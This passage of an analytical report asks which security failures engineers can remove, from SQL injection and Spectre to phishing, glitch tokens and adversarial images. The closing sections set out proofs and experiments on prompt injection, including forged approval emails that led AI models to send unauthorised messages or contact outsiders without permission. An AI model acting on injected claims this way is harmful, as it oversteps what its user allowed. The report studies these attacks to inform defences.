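First American, a US company that insures buyers against problems with a property's ownership, had a website for sharing documents from house sales. In May 2019, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the site had exposed about 885 million records, including bank account numbers and tax documents. Anyone with a link to one document could open other customers' documents, because the site didn't check who was requesting them. New York's financial regulator later said that the exposure went back to 2014, and that the company's testers had found it in December 2018, five months before Krebs's report.

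The site was partly working as intended. Staff sent links to people outside the company, such as buyers, sellers and lenders, who could open the documents without an account. Whether an outsider should see a particular document depended on who was involved in the sale, and the code had no record of that. A compiler or scanner would have found no error, because the program correctly fetched the document requested.

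The safety precondition for a database command is the same in every program: no stranger may write any part of it. Google's engineers could therefore prevent SQL injection by expressing that precondition once, as a type, and using it everywhere. Missing authorization is different because the precondition for showing a document varies between organisations and sometimes changes from week to week. A teacher may see the marks of pupils in her class, but perhaps she loses that access when she moves to another school, while a supply teacher has it on Tuesdays.

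Software can still remove part of the problem. A framework can deny all access by default and make the developer write a rule for every page, which would prevent bugs caused by forgetting to write one. But the framework can't check whether the rule is right. A developer who has to write something may well write "any logged-in user", and the bug is then incorrect authorization, which MITRE ranks 17th, instead of missing authorization. That is still an improvement, because a reviewer can spot a bad rule more easily than a missing one.

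Missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth in MITRE's ranking in a year. In the three weeks to 4 January 2026, Wordfence (2026) recorded 190 cases of it in WordPress software, compared with 166 of cross-site scripting. As with the other figures here, some of the rise may come from better searching. Patchstack says that attackers exploited broken access control, a wider category that includes missing authorization, more than any other kind of vulnerability on the sites it protects. General-purpose filters have trouble stopping these attacks because the requests look like normal ones from a logged-in user.

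### Spectre and the price of speed

Engineers sometimes know exactly what causes a vulnerability but keep the cause because it is useful. Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor a few hundred times as long as adding two numbers. To avoid waiting, fast processors predict what the program will do next and carry on. This saves time if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, they discard the results and go back. Nearly every modern laptop, phone and server relies on this technique, called speculative execution.

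Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading from it. While the processor waits for the list's length, it may guess that the check will pass and read a secret value from far outside the list. The processor discards the value when the check fails, but the value may already have influenced what is in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. By measuring how long later reads take, an attacker may be able to work out the secret value. A channel that leaks information through timing or other physical effects is called a side channel.

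The attack, which Kocher, Horn and colleagues named Spectre, became public in January 2018. In *Spectre Attacks* (2019), they noted that preventing speculative execution would stop it but would make processors much slower. Raspberry Pi's co-founder Eben Upton explained in January 2018 that the company's computers were immune because their simple processors didn't speculate in this way, but few people would have accepted one in place of their laptop.

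Spectre also bypasses the safe abstractions that worked well against buffer overflows. A list module may correctly check every position, but the processor can run ahead of the check. McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, tried to fix this in software. Their paper *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) concluded that no known software remedy was complete, and that such side channels "lie at the foundation of optimization".

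Chrome instead began to run different websites in separate processes, whose memory the operating system keeps apart, so that a malicious site can reach little data worth stealing. In this report's terms, that contains the failure without removing it. In 2018, Google said the change increased Chrome's memory use on desktop computers by 10–13%.

Processor makers have meanwhile patched one variant after another. In *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich bypassed Intel's hardware protections and showed that the problem affected its processors going back to 2018. Intel's fix slowed one of the tested processors by up to 2.7%. Customers will accept a slowdown of a few percent for each patch, so the patches continue, but nobody has found a way to remove the whole class of vulnerabilities without slowing processors more than buyers of fast computers would accept.

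### Phishing and human judgement

In phishing, an attacker deceives a person instead of exploiting a bug. A typical message appears to come from an employer or a bank and links to a copy of its login page, where the victim types in a password. The standard defence has long been to train people to recognise such messages, often by sending them simulated ones and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks.

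Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and compared employees given different kinds of training with employees given none. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. The content of the message mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients fell for a request to update their Outlook password, but about 30% fell for a message about holiday policy. Employees who completed an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

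An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), had more discouraging results. The researchers followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that the training usually given to people who fail a simulated phishing test could make them more susceptible to phishing. They suggest that the training may have given employees a false sense of security. Employees' reports of suspicious messages did help the company detect new campaigns quickly, but an attacker needs only one person to type in a password.

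Security keys work even if the person falls for the message. A security key is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone when logging in. For each website, it creates a separate pair of mathematically linked keys, gives the site the public one and never reveals the private one. At login:

1. The site sends a fresh random number.
2. The browser passes the number to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually visiting.
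3. The device uses the private key for that address to sign a reply, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

Even a convincing copy of a bank's login page has a different address. The device has no key for that address, so it can't produce a reply the bank would accept. The victim may still type in a password, but the attacker can't log in with that alone. Passkeys use the same method, with the private key stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager.

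Google began to require security keys for its staff in early 2017. In July 2018, it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. Google reported this result itself, and there was no comparison group. An attack on Cloudflare, an internet services company, comes closer to a test. According to Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), at least 76 employees received text messages leading to a fake login page, and three entered their passwords. The attackers couldn't get in because every employee had to use a security key. At about the same time, a very similar attack on the communications company Twilio succeeded.

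Keys protect a login only if there is no easier way in. Many services let a user who has lost a key log in with a password and a code sent by text message, and an attacker can ask for those instead. Malware can also steal the proof of login that a browser stores afterwards. Keys also can't help when the victim is tricked into doing the harm directly, as when an accountant pays a fake invoice that seems to come from a supplier. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 put reported losses from this kind of business email fraud at about $2.8 billion. Companies that require keys have nearly eliminated the theft of logins by phishing, but tricking people into sending money persists.

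### Does old code have to stay?

The argument from slow adoption depends on old code being too expensive to replace, which was a reasonable assumption until recently. Rewriting a large program used to take a team years, during which users got few new features, and Google chose to leave most of Android's C and C++ in place.

In 2026, AI agents made some software rewrites much cheaper. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support,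 and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or around 15 cents a line.

At that price, the size of an old codebase is no longer a good general reason not to replace it, and forecasts that rely on that reason need revising. A company may be able to port its C++ to a memory-safe language instead of waiting years for people to find the old bugs one at a time. The same tools could replace every database command that a program builds by joining strings with a parameterised query. A port needs thorough tests to check that it behaves like the original, and putting much of the code in `unsafe` blocks would lose some of the benefit. But these are ordinary engineering problems, and two examples within months suggest that capable teams can handle them.

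Making software easier to rewrite does much less to address the other causes of vulnerabilities. A faithful port of First American's website would have exposed the same 885 million records, because the original lacked the rule needed to protect them. An AI agent could read a company's policies and propose rules, but someone who knows the business would have to confirm them. Rewriting code in Rust also wouldn't remove processor flaws caused by speculative execution or stop an accountant from paying a fake invoice.

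Cost is also only part of the problem with scattered ownership. Both rewrites had an engineer who wanted the change and an organisation that would ship it. Patchstack reported that 46% of the WordPress vulnerabilities of 2025 had no fix when they became public, although many such fixes take only a few lines of code. However little a rewrite costs, a developer who has abandoned a plugin won't commission it, and a site owner who hasn't updated since 2023 won't install it.

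AI also adds new code. Patchstack expects web agencies to generate custom plugins on demand, which would mean many more small programs that few people review. These could bring more SQL injection unless coding agents reliably use parameterised queries, because WordPress will still accept unparameterised ones.

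## Structural features that predict whether a failure lasts

SQL injection has disappeared from Google's applications but persists in WordPress plugins, although developers of both have had the same fix for nearly twenty years. The existence of a fix is therefore a poor predictor of how long a failure will last. The software cases suggest seven better questions, which can be tested on a few old failures in machine learning.

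### Seven questions about a failure

1. Can a machine check for the forbidden event? The obvious rule for a database command, that someone has put it together safely, is too vague for a compiler. As Kern explains, Google's engineers swapped it for a stricter rule about where the text comes from. This forbids some harmless commands, but developers can do without them. Such a substitute may not exist for every rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and security firms, argues that words like "harmful" and "sensitive" depend too much on context for formal policy languages.
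2. Is the check local? A list module can check a position by itself, but whether a piece of memory in a C program is still in use may depend on distant code.
3. Can trusted and untrusted input travel in separate channels? Parameterised queries and non-executable memory both keep them apart, though attackers found a way round non-executable memory.
4. Does the software still do its job without the flaw? No shop misses SQL injection, but a processor without speculative execution is slow.
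5. Does a fix reach everyone by default? Google's compiler checks apply to all its developers, whereas the owner of a WordPress site has to install each plugin's update.
6. Can an attacker adapt and retry cheaply?
7. Is a low failure rate good enough? One misspelt word in ten thousand hardly matters. One unprotected database command in ten thousand may be the one that an attacker finds.

The table leaves out the questions about attackers and failure rates because their answers are the same for every software vulnerability. An attacker can keep trying, and one hole may be enough. Without any variation in the answers, we can't tell from the software record whether these questions matter. The coding in the table is our own judgement.

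| Failure and setting | Machine can check | Local check | Separate channels | Job still done | Fix by default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, Google's applications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Memory-safety bugs, Rust outside `unsafe` blocks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Cross-site scripting, Google's newer applications | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nearly removed |
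| Format-string bugs, C programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Nearly removed |
| Logins stolen by phishing, firms that require security keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly removed |
| Spectre, fast processors | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Contained |
| Memory-safety bugs, C and C++ | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Persistent |
| SQL injection, WordPress plugins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Persistent |
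| Request forgery, WordPress plugins | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Persistent |
| Missing authorization, web applications | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Persistent |
| Fake invoices sent by email | No | No | No | No | No | Persistent |

Several entries are open to dispute. Google's fix for cross-site scripting converts untrusted text instead of sending it separately, so the "partly" in that row could be a "no". For missing authorization, a machine can check that a page has an access rule but not that the rule is right. Whether a C program would still do its job depends on how much slowdown or rewriting its owner will accept. The phishing row relies mostly on what Google and Cloudflare have said about themselves.

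The main pattern would hold under any of these changes. In all five rows where engineers removed or nearly removed the failure, a machine can check a local rule, and the software still does its job when the rule is enforced. Separate channels look helpful but optional, since Rust works without them.

The two WordPress plugin rows have all these properties, yet the failures persist. The clearest difference from Google's rows is that the fix isn't the default. But removing a failure mostly consists of making the fix the default, so that column comes close to restating the outcome. It is probably fairer to read the other columns as a guide to whether engineers can remove a failure, and the default column as a record of whether anyone in that setting has had the power to impose the fix.

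### Output in the wrong format

Programs that use a language model often need its answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so that another program can read it. Models used to leave out a field or put a price in quotation marks, which made that program fail. Developers coped by rewording the request or asking again.

Constrained decoding puts a filter between the model and the choice of token. At each step, the model gives every token $t$ a probability $p(t)$. Software that knows the required format sets $m(t)$ to 1 if the token could legally come next and to 0 if it couldn't, and then chooses using the adjusted probabilities

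$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_s m(s)\,p(s)}$$

Software that enforces an output format gives forbidden tokens a probability of exactly zero, whereas training only makes them improbable. For example, if the format requires a number after "price", the software blocks a quotation mark even if the model gave it a high probability.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a 2024 model with this filter followed complicated formats 100% of the time, while a 2023 GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. That comparison overstates the filter's effect, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand formats better. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks, with and without a filter. Eight of the 70 outputs broke the required format without a filter, and none did with either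 of two filtering programs. The guarantee that outputs will never break the format comes from how the filter works. The test mainly confirms that the programs implement it properly, since 70 outputs would be weak evidence for the guarantee on their own. The faster program slowed most of the models by less than 4%.

The guarantee fails if a reply reaches its maximum length in the middle of a field, and it covers only the parts of a format that the filter's programmers have built in. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) therefore scored six filtering programs on how much of the format language they cover as well as on how often their output complies.

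An answer can fit the required format and still be wrong. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to search the web and send an email. The smallest model always requested only the search, whether or not a filter was used, and the format allowed that. Another model requested both and got full marks from an automatic scorer, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that developers who track only valid formats, or only the model's accuracy, miss how the two affect each other.

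The questions correctly predict that this failure would disappear, because the forbidden event is easy to define, the filter needs only the text generated so far, and nobody wants broken JSON. But the filter removes only formatting errors, and a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

### Arithmetic and glitch tokens

Early chatbots were bad at long multiplication. A model writes the answer to 4,817 × 369 from left to right, starting with the 1 of 1,777,473, but the leading digits depend on carries from digits it hasn't written yet. The usual remedy is to let the model call a calculator or write a short program. Ordinary software then does the multiplication and adds the result to the model's token sequence. Calculation errors disappear wherever the tool runs, as we would expect from the questions, but the model can still choose the wrong numbers, for example by deducting sales tax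 from a price that never included it.

Models have also become better at arithmetic without tools, just as they stopped misspelling common words. Someone applying the table's questions to spelling would have wrongly expected the errors to last, because no machine checked spelling against a local rule and no separate channel carried it. The errors declined because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, and because readers don't mind a rare mistake. The table describes removal by construction, but a failure that people can tolerate at a low rate can also be resolved when models learn to make it rarely enough.

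In a third failure, a set of odd tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely and sometimes reply with insults. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported these tokens in February 2023. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces such "glitch tokens" to a mismatch between the text used to choose a model's tokens and the text used to train it. Developers first choose the vocabulary of tokens, usually by merging letters that often occur together in a sample of text. They then train the model, possibly on different text. If a username is common in the sample but almost absent from the training text, it gets a token whose meaning the model never learns.

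The string " davidjl" is probably a case of this. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, noted that GPT-4 read it as "jndl" or "jspb", and that the string may come from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum for counting.

Glitch tokens have persisted even though they look easy to remove. Land and Bartolo showed how to find them automatically, nobody needs them, and the most spectacular examples soon stopped working in ChatGPT. For *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one test. This category is much broader than tokens that provoke insults, and up to 29% of a model's failing tokens failed only the counting test. Still, many failing tokens cause practical trouble. One model, given "fortawesome"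 (the name of an icon library) as a single token, described a game about building forts. On samples of failing tokens from five models, accuracy averaged 45% in answering questions about the tokens, copying them and completing code that contained them. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

The obvious repair, deleting the merge that creates a faulty token, can also break good tokens. Without the merge that creates the faulty token "rastructure", for example, the software can't build the good token "Infrastructure". In one model, deleting all the merges that create faulty tokens fixed 41% of those tokens but broke 6.5% of the good ones, and the total number of faulty tokens rose. Tang and colleagues instead replace each faulty token with a sequence of good ones that spells the same text. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average, broke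 none of the good ones, and added less than 0.1% to response times.

A repair that good may still spread, since it is only two months old. But developers have been able to find these tokens since 2024 and have mostly left them alone, presumably because few users type one. Abandoned WordPress plugins similarly stay vulnerable because the people who could fix them have little reason to. The seven questions should have included one about whether that reason exists.

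### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. They have worked on the problem for more than a decade and still haven't solved it, even on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks.

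Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the standard test, an attacker may change every number by up to 8, and robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined an ordinary network that labeled 95% of untouched pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

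Attacks work because a classifier's answer depends on all 3,072 numbers in the image. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number would make the wrong answer more likely. Thousands of changes, each too small to see, can together change the label.

Researchers proposed many defences, and others kept breaking them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting doctored pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven mainly made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. This stopped the standard attacks, but pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. The researchers estimated the gradient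 in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

A designer's failure to break their own defence has proved to be weak evidence that it works. By 2020, designers knew they had to test their defences against adaptive attackers, and many tried, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked on all of them, so the team had to tailor its attacks to each one.

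One approach did survive. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while they train it, and teach it to label the attacked pictures correctly. If $x$ is a picture with correct label $y$, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $L$ measures how wrong the network $f_\theta$ is, training looks for the settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

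In adversarial training, an inner step finds the worst change that the attacker could make, and an outer step adjusts the network to reduce the damage. Athalye and colleagues put the robust accuracy of a network trained this way at 47%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) has the best score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for these defences, at 75.28%. It filters out small variations inside networks that have already had adversarial training. On harder datasets with more kinds of object, its best scores were 44.78% and 62.12%.

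Those gains come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the record-holding robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. About half of the comparisons used models of exactly the same design, and those gave much the same range, from 4 to 14 points.

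More computing power alone is unlikely to solve this. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes and estimated by extrapolation that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then used to train chatbots. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that a proposed defence, letting a model do more computation per answer, loses its effect when the attack comes through an image.

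Part of the shortfall comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked pictures to a small group of people, who were right only about 90% of the time because some of the changes had altered what the picture seemed to show. A perfect classifier would therefore score around 90%, and today's record is about 15 points below that. In 2018 the gap was about 43 points, so the field had closed roughly two thirds of it by 2024. Bunzel found no newer entry on the leaderboard in July 2026, although that may only mean researchers have moved on to chatbots.

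Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why progress is so hard. Real photographs of cats vary in roughly 20 independent ways, but the pictures that a network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways, and most of them look like noise to a person. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every point, so almost any photograph of a dog has a "cat" picture nearby. In 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these sets had fewer dimensions. This correlation doesn't prove that reducing the dimensions would cure the problem, but it fits the observation that a patch for one attack leaves many others available.

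The seven questions predict this outcome well. A classifier should agree with what a person would see, but no machine can check whether it does. Researchers instead limit the change to each pixel value to 8, which is a poor substitute because some changes within the limit alter what people see. The attacker's changes sit in the same pixels as the picture, so nobody can separate the two into different channels. Known defences make the classifier worse at its job, and an attacker with a copy of the network can retry with little effort. A security camera that one in four disguised intruders can fool would still be of little use as a security boundary.

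### How far to trust the pattern

Those answers, like every entry in the software table, came from someone who already knew the outcome. In 2000, a careful person might well have written "no" under "machine can check" for SQL injection, because a compiler couldn't determine who had written a piece of text. The rule became checkable once engineers thought of recording the origin of text in its type. A "no" in the table is therefore weaker evidence than a "yes", because it can mean that a rule is impossible to check or only that nobody has yet found a checkable way to state it.

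Eleven cases are also very few. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, and the table covers only seven of them if "partly" counts as "no". Format-string bugs and SQL injection in WordPress plugins have the same answers, yet only format-string bugs nearly vanished. The cases aren't independent either, since four of the five successes rest largely on Google's own reports.

Publicity biases the sample in both directions. Companies have good reason to publish how they removed a vulnerability and will probably keep quiet about a new framework that changed nothing. But MITRE's rankings keep persistent weaknesses in the news, while few people remember mistakes that compilers began to reject decades ago.

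A forecaster might hope to avoid these problems by counting how often engineers have removed a class of failure. But the answer depends on what counts as one class:

| Way of counting | Removed | Removed or nearly removed |
|---|---|---|
| One class per type of failure, across all settings | 0 of 8 (0%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| As in the table of eleven cases | 2 of 11 (18%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Finer classes and settings | 3 of 15 (20%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

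The coarse count merges Google's SQL injection with everyone else's and treats all phishing as one class, so only format-string bugs come close to being removed. The fine count separates buffer overflows from use-after-free bugs, both in Rust and in C and C++, and adds SQL injection and request forgery in WordPress's well-maintained core. Every row uses the same facts, but the base rate ranges from zero to just over half.

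Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies don't show which group to use. The person planning a kitchen renovation could get a different estimate by looking at the builder's past jobs instead of the neighbours' kitchens. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, because data ends up working as a command. It also resembles phishing, because a message persuades its reader to do something, and adversarial examples, because an attacker searches for inputs that a neural network mishandles. The forecast depends largely on which of these comparisons the forecaster picks.

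The pattern in the table is more reliable than the percentages because it stays the same however the classes are split or merged. Engineers removed a failure by construction only where a machine could check a local rule and the software still did its job with that rule enforced. Constrained decoding and calculators also fit this pattern. Glitch tokens show that a failure can meet both conditions and still last, so the conditions look closer to necessary than sufficient. The evidence is too limited to support a numerical probability, but it suggests asking what the checkable rule would be whenever someone claims that a failure is about to disappear.

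### Models that update overnight and copies that never do

The largest difference between the old software cases and AI is how a fix spreads. WordPress site owners install updates one site at a time, but most people use chatbots that run on the developer's computers. A fix to the model or the software around it can reach all of them within a day.

Glitch tokens are an early example of a failure that OpenAI didn't fix in all its models at once. Nine days after Rumbelow and Watkins published their findings, they added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. Other OpenAI models still malfunctioned.

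Central control spreads mistakes as quickly as fixes. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) describes an optimisation that made the model choose slightly wrong numbers when picking tokens, so ChatGPT gave users nonsense until OpenAI found the cause and rolled out a fix. Retraining can also undo a fix by changing a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, whereas a patch to ordinary code normally stays in place.

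For hosted models, then, central updating should shorten the long delays in patching that let SQL injection persist. That is a reason to expect some AI failures to fade faster than the history of software suggests. But central updating helps only when developers have a fix to send, and slow updating isn't why adversarial examples have persisted.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a downloaded copy stays the same unless its owner replaces it. Tang and colleagues' ten models include Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and the faulty tokens are still in them. The repair Tang and colleagues developed doesn't change the model, but each operator would have to install it. It also works for only one version of a model, so an operator who retrains the model has to rebuild the repair, which takes up to about two hours on eight specialised processors.

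How much old copies of a model matter depends on who chooses the model. In prompt injection, the intended victim or their employer chooses, and can switch to a newer or hosted model. In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses, so an old copy that is easy to jailbreak remains useful for as long as anyone keeps the file, at least for tasks the old model can do well enough.

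## Proofs that some failures cannot be reduced to zero

Defences for image classifiers have been failing for more than a decade, but that doesn't prove that the next one will fail. Since 2023, researchers have published theorems that prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucinations in language models can't be reduced to zero. Each theorem depends on assumptions that some systems don't meet.

### One table of vectors for everybody's words

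A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which it looks up in a table called the embedding. The table has one row for each token, so the word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Each layer of the model then updates the vectors with information from other parts of the sequence. The updated vectors are called hidden states.

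Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue from this shared embedding table that training can never guarantee protection against prompt injection. Their security property covers decisions such as refusing a request, using a tool or writing to the model's memory. It requires that any two untrusted texts with the same meaning lead to each decision with exactly the same probability, however they are worded or encoded.

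The argument starts with a guessing game. Someone sees a single vector and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that never overlap. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a hidden state can take only three values:

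| Hidden state | Share of trusted text | Share of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 70% |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, so $\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6$, and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6) = 0.2$. The guesser gets this error by answering "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and tossing a coin for B. The error would be zero only if the distance were 1.

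Pant and colleagues then point out that untrusted text affects the model's decisions, since a model that gave an email no weight couldn't summarise it. Finally, people can reword a text in endless ways and training covers only some of them, so good behaviour on the wordings in the training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. They conclude that these points together rule out a perfect defence that works only inside the shared vectors.

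The theorem does not cover three kinds of design. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate networks that meet only at a restricted interface. Another physically blocks untrusted tokens from influencing the parts of the calculation that make decisions. In the third, an ordinary program outside the model decides whether the model may use a tool or write to memory.

### Gaps in the injection theorem

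The raw vectors for trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap, but this matters little because a single word like "the" doesn't reveal who wrote it. The hidden states matter more because they carry context, such as whether a word comes after the marker that opens an email. Pant and colleagues assume, without proof, that the distributions of hidden states for trusted and untrusted text also overlap.

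To support the assumption, they compared system prompts with users' messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.61 at the model's input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer they measured. But this statistic isn't the total variation distance, and it can be close to zero for two distributions that don't overlap at all. For example, the even and odd numbers up to 1,000 are spread out almost identically, but anyone can tell them apart without error.

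A better reason to expect some overlap is that attackers choose their own text and can make it resemble a developer's. Pant and colleagues define the smallest distance that an attacker with a given budget can achieve. They expect this distance to shrink as the budget grows, but they don't prove it.

The last step of the proof also goes too far, from "training can't guarantee the right decision on a new wording" to "the model makes the wrong decision on some new wording". Testing a calculator on a million sums doesn't guarantee that its next answer will be right, but the calculator may well be right every time. In the paper's small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injections. Their replies changed in length and tone, which Pant and colleagues concede doesn't violate the property under its strict definition.

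So the theorem supports the narrower claim that training on examples can't provide the kind of guarantee that Google's TrustedSqlString type provides for database commands. It doesn't establish how often a trained model will still fail. The theorem is compatible with one injection in five succeeding, or one in a trillion.

One of the proposed ways around this limit is doubtful too. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer on, as an early example of the separation they propose. These vectors label each word by its source, but the model still has to learn to act on the labels. Pant and colleagues make the same point about a token's position in the sequence, arguing that even perfect knowledge of where the untrusted text is doesn't stop that text from influencing a decision. The same seems true of ASIDE's labels, unless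 something also blocks the influence.

### How far prompt injection resembles a buffer overflow

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker can get data to run as code because both share one memory. They liken the filters now put around language models to stack canaries and address randomisation, and separating instructions from data to non-executable memory. They identify no existing counterpart to memory-safe languages. They estimate that a mature set of defences took about three decades to develop after overflows were discovered, and they date the discovery of prompt injection to around 2022.

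Today's filters for language models, like the partial defences for memory, make attacks harder but do not remove the cause.

Rust eliminated memory bugs while still keeping a program's code and data in one memory. Its compiler enforces a rule about which parts of memory each operation may touch. A shared channel can therefore be safe if a machine can check how programs use it, but nobody has found an equivalent rule for text.

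Non-executable memory is also a poor model for an assistant. A processor can block data from being executed because most programs never need to run data as code. But an assistant asked to "reply to anything in my inbox that needs a quick yes or no" has to act on what strangers have written, so it can't treat every email as inert data.

### The refund that may have been approved

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a result that doesn't depend on vectors. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should help with the refund if the claim is true, but not if it is false.

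Suppose the agent has no way to check, so a genuine email and a forged one look identical to it. Whatever its policy, it must then pay with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It pays the forger with probability $p$ and turns away the honest employee with probability $1-p$, and

$$p + (1 - p) = 1.$$

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more, and better training can lower one only by raising the other. For example, an agent that pays 90% of the time pays nine in ten forgers and refuses one in ten honest employees.

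Human clerks face the same problem, as when an accountant pays a fake invoice. Perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't solve it, because the data itself is deliberately false.

The proof doesn't apply if the agent can verify the claim by looking up approvals in the company's records, checking a digital signature or asking the user, because it can then tell the two emails apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that indistinguishable cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each way of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent. They don't prove that such cases exist in every deployment.

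The theorem also doesn't cover how often forgeries arrive. If one request in 1,000 is forged, an agent that always pays is wrong only that often, which a company might accept for bus fares. But the rate would probably soon rise once forgers noticed that the agent always paid.

Their experiments show something slightly different from the theorem. An automated attacker that kept revising its emails got an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised messages in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The assistant mistook a sender's false claim for the user's permission. But the user's real instructions had reached it separately from the email, so the two cases were not identical, and a model with better judgement could have told them apart.

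Clearer user instructions can also remove some of the ambiguity. In another test of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 contacted outsiders without permission in 34% of them. When the user added a sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 0%. The same sentence cut the older GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

### A small chance that a prompt can raise

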